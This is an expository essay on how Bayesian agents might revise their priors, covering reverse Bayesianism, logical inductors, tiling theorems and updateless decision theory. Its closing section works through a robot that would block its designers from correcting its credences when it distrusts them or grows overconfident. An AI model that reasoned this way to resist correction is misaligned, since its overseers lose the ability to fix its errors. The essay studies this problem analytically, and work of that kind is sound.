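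These worries are serious because, after any 100 tosses, Ann could invent the hypothesis that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order. This hypothesis gives the results a probability of 1, compared with 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for a fair coin. If she now gives it a prior of one in a million and updates on the same tosses, she will become practically certain of it. If she had thought of such hypotheses beforehand, she would have had to divide her credence among all 2¹⁰⁰ possible orders, and the tosses would not have favoured these hypotheses as a group over "fair". Keeping the old prior prevents this kind of cheating, and an agent that abandons it needs some other protection, such as testing the new prior on fresh tosses.

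### Dropping a prior after a surprise

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes an agent with a built-in rule for replacing its prior. The agent considers several priors and assigns each a probability, which gives it a "prior over priors". It also has a threshold, ε, and proceeds as follows.

1. It uses the most probable of its priors and ignores the others.
2. If it learns something to which this prior gave a probability above ε, it conditions as usual.
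3. If the probability was ε or less, it goes back to its prior over priors, conditions that on the news, and picks whichever prior is now the most probable. It then conditions the chosen prior on the news.

Suppose Ben follows this rule with a threshold of 0.05. His prior over priors gives 0.9 to "the coin is fair" and 0.1 to "the coin is weighted". He then hears how many of ten tosses landed heads.

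| Heads in ten | Probability if fair | What Ben does | His credence in heads next | An ordinary Bayesian's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.117 | Keeps "fair" | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.044 | Reconsiders and picks "fair" again | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.010 | Switches to "weighted" | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Ben ignores moderate evidence and then overreacts to strong evidence. The rule is designed partly to fit evidence that people overreact to dramatic news. An earlier version of the paper, Ortoleva (2010), gives the example of an investor who conditions on market data in normal times but looks for a new economic model after a financial crisis. Until something surprises him, Ben behaves just like Cara, who is certain that her coin is fair, but unlike her he can recover from being wrong.

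If ε is zero, the agent conditions whenever it can, and can still respond to an event it had given zero probability. Ortoleva replaces the axiom that leads to conditioning with only the assumption that an agent's reactions aren't circular. Suppose learning A would make the agent sure of B, learning B would make it sure of C, and learning C would make it sure of A. The agent must then have the same preferences after learning A as after learning C. *Learning as Hypothesis Testing* applies the model to information such as "if A, then B", which doesn't rule out outcomes as simply as conditioning requires.

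The rule has two drawbacks as a standard for a rational agent. First, the threshold makes the agent sensitive to irrelevant detail. If Ben's threshold were 0.005, he would keep "fair" after hearing that nine of the tosses landed heads. But he would switch if he heard the exact order, because any particular order has a probability of only 1/1,024 under "fair". Yet the order tells him nothing more about which of the two coins he has. Second, a bookmaker who knew Ben's threshold could predict his switches and exploit them with a diachronic Dutch book.

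Ortoleva accepts that an agent with a prior over priors should, on the standard view, average them instead of using only the likeliest. The defence of using only the likeliest is that considering every model takes a lot of effort, and that simple theories sometimes predict better because they don't overfit. Ben might endorse this rule to save effort, but he wouldn't expect it to make him more accurate than averaging. The rule also lets him choose only among priors he already had in mind, so it can't help him if he has never thought of a coin that alternates.

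### Noticing a new possibility

Suppose Ann hears for the first time that some trick coins alternate. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, known as reverse Bayesianism. If π₀ is her probability function before she notices the new possibility and π₁ is the one after, the rule as *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it is

$$\frac{\pi_1(X)}{\pi_1(Y)}=\frac{\pi_0(X)}{\pi_0(Y)}$$

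whenever X and Y are both events she could already describe. Conditioning removes possibilities and scales up the rest, and this rule adds possibilities and scales down the rest. If Ann gives the alternating coin 0.2, her credences in "fair" and "weighted" fall from 0.5 to 0.4 each. If she gives it 0.02, they fall to 0.49. The rule doesn't tell her which to choose.

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies someone who keeps coming across new kinds of object. A birdwatcher who thinks the next bird is twice as likely to be a robin as a wren should still think so after seeing her first hoopoe. Economists still use this rule. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies it to a principal, such as an insurer, who may be unaware of some types of people she deals with.

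The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. Suppose Ben's odds on a coin being fair rather than weighted are nine to one, and he then discovers that shops sell trick coins that alternate. He might reasonably conclude that trick coins of all kinds are more common than he thought, and lower his odds to four to one. Reverse Bayesianism would keep them at nine to one. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, also depart from the rule, in a model whose agents can reason about their own unawareness. They note that telling someone something may both inform her and widen her awareness.

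*Unforeseen Evidence* separates these effects into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibilities, keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, and then conditions on whatever it learned in discovering them. Suppose Ben thinks his discovery was 2.25 times as likely with a weighted coin as with a fair one. His odds that the coin is fair would stay at nine to one in the first step and fall to four to one in the second.

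This repairs the rule, but Ben can't get the figure of 2.25 from his old prior, which gave no probability to anything involving such shops. He has to come up with it now, along with a probability for the alternating coin. The old prior alone gives him no basis for endorsing or rejecting either number. The accuracy argument for keeping a prior doesn't apply here either, because it compares two sets of credences about the same possibilities.

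### Would a larger prior have been enough?

Defenders of a fixed prior have a reply to all these proposals. If an alternating coin is worth considering now, Ann should have given it some probability from the start and then updated by conditioning. Ortoleva's agent could likewise have averaged over its priors, and a statistician who might want to revise a model could put a prior over the alternatives.

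The reply is strong when the agent can list the alternatives. Suppose Ann sets aside 1% of her credence for an alternating coin and divides the rest equally between "fair" and "weighted". After ten alternating tosses, her credence that it alternates is 0.90. If the coin turns out to be fair or weighted after all, setting aside the 1% raises her total logarithmic loss only slightly, by at most −ln 0.99 (about 0.01) over any number of tosses.

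But if Ann's prior already gives the alternating coin no probability, she can't endorse even this small precaution. By that prior, it has a downside and is certain never to help her. The reply shows which prior she should have started with, but not how to get there from the one she has.

Larger priors also quickly become hard to compute with. To cover every repeating pattern up to twenty tosses long, Ann would need about two million hypotheses. Even these would leave out a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. Demski gives this coin to an agent that treats the tosses as independent and starts with every bias equally likely. The agent's credence in heads would swing forever between about 1/6 and 5/6.

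The agent could add that pattern too, but it has no obvious place to stop. Gelman and Shalizi say that a prior covering every model compatible with what we know would be "a mess we simply could not work with". Demski says that some worlds are too big for any agent to model exactly. If two agents play rock-paper-scissors, neither can perfectly predict an opponent who predicts her and then does something else.

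Ann also has to decide how much probability each addition gets. Sometimes this hardly matters. If she had set aside one in a million for the alternating coin instead of 1%, ten tosses would have raised her credence in it only to 0.001, but twenty would have raised it to about 0.5. How a hypothesis spreads its probability over the possible chances of heads can matter more. Suppose she compares "fair" with "biased by an unknown amount" and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses. If the second hypothesis makes every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, the tosses favour "fair" by a factor of 1.1. If it covers only chances from 0.5 to 0.7, they favour "biased" by a factor of 4.4. She would estimate the chance of heads at about 0.6 under either version. This sensitivity is one reason Gelman and Shalizi distrust the posterior probabilities of whole models.

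A prior over priors doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because someone has to choose it too. According to one of Mayo's commenters, an analyst who adds more levels of priors has less need to check the model but gets vaguer answers, while one who stops early must check whether the model is good enough.

The hardest case is a possibility that nobody has thought of. Ann could include "none of the above" among her hypotheses, but to condition on 60 heads in 100 tosses, she would have to know how likely that result is if the truth is something she can't describe. Any number she picks would amount to a further hypothesis about the coin. Gelman and Shalizi also warn that such a hypothesis would substantially affect her credences in all the others. Afterwards, an observer could construct a larger prior from which Ann would have reached her new credences by conditioning, but she couldn't have used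 a prior she didn't have.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

Ann can at least work out what her prior implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer program that outputs whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who hasn't done the calculation might reasonably give each answer a credence of 0.5, then do it and become certain without observing anything new. But standard probability theory requires people to be as sure of every logical truth as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, so it doesn't allow for learning anything by thinking.

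The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already defended a more permissive view, radical probabilism, for other reasons. Ordinary conditioning assumes that an agent changes its credences only because of observations, becomes certain of what it observes, and keeps the same credences conditional on the observation. Jeffrey's rule, which Roussos adapted for expert reports, drops the requirement of certainty. Radical probabilism drops all three assumptions. Demski says a radical probabilist can in effect "decide to have a different prior".

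Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues against the third assumption. When we learn that a claim is true, we may also change our minds about what makes it true. For example, Ann might learn that someone is in the kitchen by hearing a cough that sounds like Ben's. This would also raise her credence that if anyone is there, it is Ben. A defender of conditioning could answer that she learned something more specific, that there was a cough like Ben's. This answer works if she already had a credence in that claim.

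Jeffrey's case relies on the fact that a diachronic Dutch book needs a foreseeable plan. An agent that can't predict the results of its own thinking doesn't have one. Its credence today must still equal the average of the credences it expects to have later, and its credences must eventually settle. If they swung forever between 0.4 and 0.6, a bookmaker could keep buying a $1 bet from the agent for 40 cents and selling it back for 60. Demski concedes that this bookmaker risks being left with a losing bet if the swings stop, so the argument isn't a Dutch book in the traditional sense.

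The agent that considered only two opposite biases never settles on either, even though it conditions perfectly. Demski thinks a better reasoner would notice the pattern and give each new toss less weight. The agent could reply that it is certain the coin isn't fair, so it has no reason to prepare for endless swings. This reply is consistent, but it relies on the false assumption that the coin isn't fair.

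Radical probabilists don't have to welcome every change. Demski gives the example of a psychedelic pill that would alter an agent's beliefs arbitrarily. The agent would refuse the pill, but it trusts the outcome of its own further thinking, so it can endorse that outcome without knowing it in advance. Demski admits that this distinction doesn't follow from the axioms, and that we have no precise account of which changes continue our own thinking rather than disrupt it. Radical probabilism also doesn't help Cara, because it still doesn't let an agent raise a credence from zero.

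### A market instead of a prior

Garrabrant and colleagues precisely define an agent that learns by thinking. They treat its credences as prices in a market. Each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.5 means that the agent will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Traders in this market are simple computer programs that look for patterns in the prices. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

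They also show how to build one. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single trading firm, with limits on what each trader can lose. It then looks for prices at which, whichever claims turn out to be true, the firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, for a total of less than $1. Such prices always exist because the traders have to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Meanwhile, a separate program proves theorems one by one, which gradually settles what the shares are worth.

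The prices come to reflect patterns long before anyone can prove the individual claims. If there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the agent learns to give a probability of about 10% to each claim that a particular distant digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the method can also handle observations. If the agent kept pricing heads at 50 cents while Ann's coin alternated, a trader could buy heads after every tails, sell heads after every heads, and make 50 cents a toss. The trader can exploit this mistake without a theory of the whole world, so the agent must eventually learn the pattern, even if it never started with a hypothesis about alternating coins.

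A logical inductor can also recover from a credence of zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you could set all its credences to zero on the 23rd day and it would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion for being one depends on long-run behaviour. To see why a price can't get stuck near zero, imagine a trader that spends 50 cents on a claim when its price falls below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader gets at least one share each time and never spends more than $1. If the price kept falling towards zero and nothing ever disproved the claim, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each of which might still pay $1, and the criterion rules out prices that allow this.

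A logical inductor also learns to trust its future credences. Roughly, for a claim φ and any probability p,

$$E_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p$$

Even if the agent now thinks φ is unlikely, its credence in φ is at least about 0.95 on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above 0.95. This condition has the same form as total trust, with the agent's later self as the expert.

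An agent's trust in its later probabilities has to be approximate, for reasons that go back to Gödel. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a consistent, sufficiently strong logical system can't prove that everything it proves is true. Exact trust runs into a similar problem with the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the agent shouldn't defer to that credence. Logical inductors avoid this problem because the theorem gives them only approximate access to their later beliefs.

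An ordinary Bayesian's first credences determine how it will respond to all later evidence, but you could replace a logical inductor's credences on any finite number of days, including the first, without affecting whether it meets the logical induction criterion. Its later credences don't come from conditioning the first ones, so it has no single prior to defend. It still has a fixed way of learning, which includes a list of traders and limits on their losses that someone had to choose. It may never learn a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit.

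The guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. In a comment on *Radical Probabilism*, Demski explains that a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs as its algorithm defines them, but not whatever beliefs its computer produces tomorrow, because a cosmic ray might have struck the computer.

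## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep its prior?

A program that can edit its own code can replace its prior or build a successor with a different one. It will judge either choice by expected value. The earlier betting example suggests it would keep its prior, because it expects to lose money if a successor with different credences places its bets. But some situations reward an agent for being disposed to act against its own later judgment. In those situations, an ordinary Bayesian wants to rewrite itself, though not by changing its prior.

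Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. The name comes from the way tiles repeat across a floor. Tiling requires an agent to trust its later self, in the sense defined earlier of not wanting to modify it. They apply the same test to people and AIs, asking whether people would want to modify an AI's decisions and whether an AI would want to interfere with people who can shut it down.

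### Agents that reason by proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote the first work on tiling in 2013, about agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some standard, such as safety. Suppose an agent like this wants to build a successor that uses the same rules of proof. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The agent therefore can't get this guarantee unless the successor uses weaker rules, and the successor's own successor would need weaker rules still.

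*The Self-Improvement Problem* groups this obstacle with work on the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would be useful. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected value only has to expect its successor to do at least as well as the alternatives, so it doesn't need a proof that the successor will always act well. Demski and colleagues build on this idea.

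Checking such agents from outside also has a limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for programs in general, whether a property will survive the next self-modification. This result doesn't show that self-modifying programs are unsafe, and it doesn't rule out proofs about particular designs.

### The counterfactual mugging

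Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging shows why an ordinary Bayesian might want to rewrite itself. Omega, a being that can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 after heads. You know all this, and the coin lands heads.

An agent that conditions on heads will refuse to pay, since paying now just loses $10. Before the toss, though, it would have valued a policy of paying at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing at $0. If it could have edited its code then, it would have made itself pay. An agent that foresees its refusal can account for it in every plan, but it still has a motive to edit itself because it would rather be an agent that pays.

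This edit would change how the agent uses its prior, but not the prior itself. After seeing heads, the agent would still give tails a weight of one half when making choices. The agent wants its later choices to follow its present credences, even where conditioning would replace those credences. If its first chance to edit itself came after it saw heads, it would have no reason to make this edit.

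Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, or UDT, makes an agent work this way from the start. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays Omega without having to rewrite itself. In Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses a response to each observation o separately:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a\;E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big)$$

Here π* is the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each observation, and u is its utility. The formula gives the action a with the highest expected utility under p, the original prior.

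Choosing responses separately can go wrong. Suppose you ask a UDT 1.0 agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability r, it values red at 5r and green at 10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. Both selves may then settle for $5. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once:

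$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*=\pi\big)$$

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy can assign different actions to different observations. Suppose Ann is updateless and, after tossing her coin once, can pay 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if the coin is weighted. Her best policy is to take the bet after heads and refuse it after tails, as she would if she had conditioned on the result. The two approaches agree here because what she does after heads doesn't affect what happens to her after tails.

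### Why UDT 1.1 leaves itself alone

Demski and colleagues represent a self-modification as an action that fixes how the agent will respond to certain observations. For any policy that includes such an action, they construct an "effective policy" under which the agent only pretends to rewrite itself but makes the same responses. The two policies look identical from outside. For example, a robot following the effective policy might pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

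They then assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could have walked in another direction, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. If π′ is a self-modifying policy and eff(π′) is its effective policy, fairness gives

$$E_p(u\mid \pi^*=\pi')=E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*=\mathrm{eff}(\pi')\big)$$

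The policy on the right involves no self-modification and is already among UDT 1.1's options. So every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative that leaves the agent unchanged, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

In this model, changing a prior amounts to changing the actions that follow from it. If updateless Ann could install Ben's prior before the toss, she would expect to refuse the bet on the weighted coin after either result and gain nothing. With her own prior, she expects to gain 0.4 − 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.075. If another prior led to actions she judged better, she could choose those actions without installing it.

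Omega's offer is fair in this sense because it depends only on what the agent would do. Ye's God violates the assumption by rewarding an agent for having certain credences, regardless of how it acts on them. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, since in an unfair world every agent that did not rewrite itself could be punished for it.

The theorem rules out only a strict preference for changing the prior, so the agent might be indifferent to a change that doesn't affect its expected utility. For example, Ann's prior rules out an alternating coin, so she would neither seek nor resist a rewrite that changed only how she would bet on one.

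### Trusting a decision not yet made

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation, so the agent has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises. They want a tiling theorem that allows for agents that can't predict exactly what their later selves will do, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle.

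UDT 1.0 is more promising, because it chooses each response while uncertain about the others. But the red and green buttons would give it a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Their first theorem about UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by requiring that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. They criticise this as "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" by the agent that its own decisions are good.

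In the next theorem, the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later but may not know which action it will choose. The proof compares leaving that choice open with having the agent rewrite itself now to force a particular response later.

1. By a finer-grained fairness assumption, rewriting itself is worth the same as pretending to do so now and making the forced response later anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best pair of actions, one now and one later.
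3. The agent assumes that if it lets its own procedure choose the second half of that pair, it will do at least as well as if it had named the action in advance.
4. It also assumes that the procedure will choose the same action when it considers the later decision separately. So the rewrite is worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent alone.

The first limitation is that each self-modification in this theorem can change only one response and can't force further modifications. A new prior would usually change many responses, so the theorem doesn't cover most replacements of a prior. Demski and colleagues expect to be able to greatly relax the restriction but not remove it, since a learning agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

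They also think the third step assumes too much. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, which they call almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and others have a framework for doing this without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* had already raised a problem for the first step. Suppose a person can either program an AI to take some action or let the AI decide for itself a thousand years later. The person's decision is probably evidence about what other humans do, while the AI's is evidence about what other advanced AIs do. If so, the action could have a different expected value if the person programs it now than if the AI chooses it later. Demski replied that tiling arguments always need assumptions,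 so we should ask under what conditions a design tiles rather than whether it does.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft, tries to weaken the third step. It allows the agent to underestimate the value of leaving the choice to its procedure by some amount ε. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so any preference for a rewrite is at most ε. If the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns what its actions are worth, the average error shrinks to zero. The draft gets this result either by making assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, or by having the agent commit to trying every combination of actions repeatedly, but less and less often.

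The second route makes the third step much more believable, but it doesn't apply to an agent that makes an important decision only once. An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose an agent strongly wanted to rewrite itself on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, but never in between. Its average preference for rewriting would approach zero, yet a single irreversible rewrite could do all the damage. The draft also still limits each rewrite to one changed response, so it doesn't extend the result to replacing a whole prior.

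### Stable by the original prior

All the expectations in Demski and colleagues' theorems use p, the agent's original prior. The theorems, like the accuracy argument, therefore show only that the agent has no reason, by the standards of that prior, to change it. If Dan, who expects the future to be unlike the past, were updateless and lived in a fair world, he would see no advantage in replacing his prior with Ann's.

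A result about actual performance must also assume that the models agents use to choose their actions are correct. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), which compares decision theories by the expected utility of the agents who follow them, makes this assumption to prove that one theory is best. It also assumes that an agent's decision theory has no direct effect on its utility, which is similar to fairness. Demski and colleagues don't need to assume that the agent's models are correct, because they measure how well the agent does by its own prior.

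People who build or rely on such an agent have good reason to use a different measure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that the prior a designer gives an agent is part of the algorithm, so we should evaluate it like the rest of the agent. The paper's standard is instead the uncertainty of the designer or a third party. By that standard, stability could make a bad design worse. If Dan were a robot, his designers might want to replace his prior, but by the theorem, he wouldn't see the need.

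### Errors that evidence doesn't remove

An ordinary Bayesian can often recover from a poor prior, as Ben did after fifty tosses. Whether an updateless agent can do the same depends on whether its choice in one situation affects how well it does in another.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, all values being equally likely, and the agent first sees some demonstration tosses. In one version, Omega's payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads given the same demonstration. The agent should then pay only if its estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If it saw ten heads in ten tosses, its estimate would be 11/12 and it would refuse. In the other version, the chance of getting the $100 equals the probability that the agent would pay, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen. Paying after ten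 heads then also helps the agent in cases where it sees a different demonstration, so it should pay regardless of the evidence.

An updateless agent acts on evidence unless its prior gives it a reason not to, and a bad prior can give it bad reasons. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives some probability to Lizard World, where lizards reward agents for following the policies an ordinary Bayesian would follow. Suppose the agent gives Lizard World a 1% chance and gives a 99% chance to being on Earth, where it will face Omega's original offer. Paying Omega is worth 0.99 × $45, or $44.55, in expectation. If the lizards would give the agent more than $4,455 for being the kind of agent that refuses, it will refuse on Earth, even after it has overwhelming evidence that it isn't in Lizard World.

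One commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem, since someone might start out confident that God will reward people after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed but thought the problem was worse for UDT, because an ordinary Bayesian can stop caring about worlds its observations rule out. Another commenter suggested that some imaginary lizards would reward the opposite behaviour and the effects might cancel out. Demski conceded that the post had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel in a broad prior that nobody had designed with this in mind.

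The problem is especially serious for agents with limited computing power. Demski and colleagues call the "prior" of a logical inductor terrible, since its early credences can be almost anything. If it based all its later decisions on those credences, it would waste most of what it learned by thinking. They would like the inductor to act as if it had updated whenever that helps, but they haven't yet worked out how to define this for an agent that learns by thinking.

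Demski also considers Eventual Learning, a rule on which an agent conditions its prior only on observations made before a cut-off date, and gradually moves that date forward. Suppose Omega came back every week, asked for $100 because of the same coin toss, and said it would have paid $10,000 a week if the toss had gone the other way. UDT would pay forever, while an agent following Eventual Learning would pay at first and then stop.

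But that agent should, according to its original prior, rewrite itself so that it keeps paying. Demski raises this objection through an imaginary critic, and in 2024 could answer that nobody had proved a tiling theorem for UDT. The 2025 theorems weaken that answer. Demski also replies that a reason according to the prior may not be a good reason, and this reply still stands. When we say that UDT handles the mugging correctly, we are assuming that its prior describes the coin correctly.

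### Choosing what to learn from

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that agents face a general trade-off between using information and keeping the advantages of commitment. Suppose Omega's offer depends on whether the trillionth digit of π is even, instead of on a coin. You may do better if your response to the offer doesn't depend on the digit, even though knowing the digit could be useful elsewhere. If you knew the digit's only other use was answering a quiz show question, you could plan to use it there and ignore it everywhere else, but usually you can't list in advance all the situations where it might be useful.

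The trade-off also arises between agents that can predict each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If you plan to see what the other driver does and swerve if she keeps going, she can exploit this by keeping going. You might therefore commit to going straight before you learn anything about her. If she reasons the same way, you crash. Soto worries that agents in such a "commitment race" might fix their plans while their priors are still badly wrong.

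Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can always respond to information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but the past self still has to use only its prior to decide which later actions may depend on which information. Two updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore wouldn't solve this, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned.

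Another commenter suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on their observations. This would remove the incentive to avoid thinking, but agents would do badly when a mugging depends on a digit of π. Soto answered that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents might not follow the same rule. According to a further comment, the obstacle comes from game theory rather than updatelessness, and Soto largely accepted this. The obstacle may be unavoidable in principle, but agents could still find good ways around it in the situations they actually face.

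Yudkowsky shows in his reply that receiving information can't make an updateless agent do worse, as judged by its prior. Soto argues that this guarantee is only as good as the prior. An agent that committed itself after three seconds' thought might have done better, by anyone else's standards, if it had waited.

### Revising the prior behind a commitment

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that an updateless agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility. In their example, Ann plays Chicken against a predictor who correctly foresees how she will respond and moves before her. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if the predictor goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

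At first, Ann knows only about normal predictors, who swerve if they foresee that she will always go straight. She therefore adopts the policy of always going straight and expects to get 0. To her surprise, the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and go straight no matter what. If the probability of a crazy predictor is c, her options have these values:

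| Ann's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy one | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| Swerve if the predictor goes straight | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If c is above 1/10, she should have planned to swerve. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its original plan. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it is now aware of, and follows whichever policy still available is best under that prior. If Ann decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 1/2, she swerves.

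She hasn't conditioned her old prior, which gave crazy predictors no probability. She also doesn't condition the new one on the fact that the predictor went straight, so she is still updateless about what she has observed. The proposal doesn't determine what the new prior should be. Macé and colleagues mention reverse Bayesianism but note the objections to it. They also want agents to be able to revise a prior after discovering better principles for setting one, but they don't work out how.

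An open-minded driver can be exploited. A normal predictor may foresee that if it goes straight, Ann will think of crazy predictors and swerve. It then goes straight and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have made it swerve and got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version of the open-minded agent that refuses to revise its plan whenever doing so would allow this kind of exploitation. But that driver would crash into every crazy predictor. If one predictor in five were crazy, she would average −2, compared with −1 for the driver who can be exploited. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior, and they prefer following that policy.

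A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that an open-minded agent gives up no expected value, as calculated with the prior it now thinks it should have started with. That is true, but the tiling theorems use the prior the agent actually started with to evaluate every policy. Soto sees open-mindedness as a way to explore which partial commitments look safest, and doesn't think it removes the trade-off between learning and commitment.

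Macé and colleagues don't settle whether an open-minded agent would stay that way if it could rewrite itself. They think it would want to become closed-minded only if staying open-minded took more computation, might lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or made others treat it differently. A closed-minded policy may be easier for others to predict, which would make it a more effective threat. Before Ann has thought of crazy predictors, she can't use her prior to judge how useful it would be to think of them. If she still wants to remain open-minded, it must be because she suspects that her prior leaves something out and trusts her later self to choose a better one.

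## How can a learning agent be built so that its prior can be corrected?

An open-minded driver has to notice for herself that her prior left something out. If the agent is an AI, its designers may notice first. They can't write a perfect prior, so they will probably want to correct the one they wrote. But an agent that judges the correction by its current prior may see it as harmful.

### When a correction looks like damage

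Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.6 that a valve will stick. Its designers are about to inspect the valve and replace that number with either 0.9 or 0.1. The robot doesn't know which they will choose, but it thinks they will pick the number nearer the truth with probability r. If it lets them go ahead, it expects a squared-error loss of

$$0.01\,r+0.81\,(1-r)\;=\;0.81-0.8\,r$$

If the robot stops its designers from changing its prior, it expects a loss of 0.24. A robot that thinks its designers are well informed, with r at 0.95, expects to lose 0.05 if it allows the change, so it will welcome it. A robot that thinks they choose at random, with r at 0.5, expects to lose 0.41, so it has the same reason to block them as to shield its memory from cosmic rays.

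The robot's estimate of r comes from its prior, so a bad prior can prevent its own correction. A robot that reasoned like Dan would expect a bad correction after a long run of good ones.

Even a robot that trusts its designers will demand more of them as it grows more confident.

| Robot's credence that the valve will stick | Loss it expects if it keeps that credence | Lowest r at which it accepts the change |
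|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | None |

If the robot's own observations take it from 0.6 to 0.97, it will start to refuse correction from designers who are right 95% of the time, even though its opinion of them hasn't changed. It would still want to hear their number, as Ann wanted to read the forecaster's card, but if they said 0.1, it would come down only to 0.63. This is reasonable if the robot has learned well, but a robot led to 0.97 by a bad prior will resist correction when it most needs it.

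Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a related objection, from Yudkowsky's organisation, to AIs that treat human preferences as something to learn about. In its example, an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy those preferences decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a best guess at the colour but isn't sure. This uncertainty doesn't help, because people would object to the paperclips themselves, whatever their colour.

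### A prior that people can read

Nobody wrote down a prior for most current AI systems. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit a large set of examples. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions fit the same examples but differ on other inputs. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences for some functions over others that come from its architecture, its training algorithm and the order of its data, among other things. These biases play much the same role as a prior, but nobody chose them because they seemed plausible.

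With enough data, a bad prior may hardly matter. A prior P is "universal" if, for every computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that P(x) is greater than c times Q(x) for every data sequence x. P's total logarithmic loss then never exceeds Q's by more than −ln c. But c may be tiny, which makes this bound of little use when data are limited.

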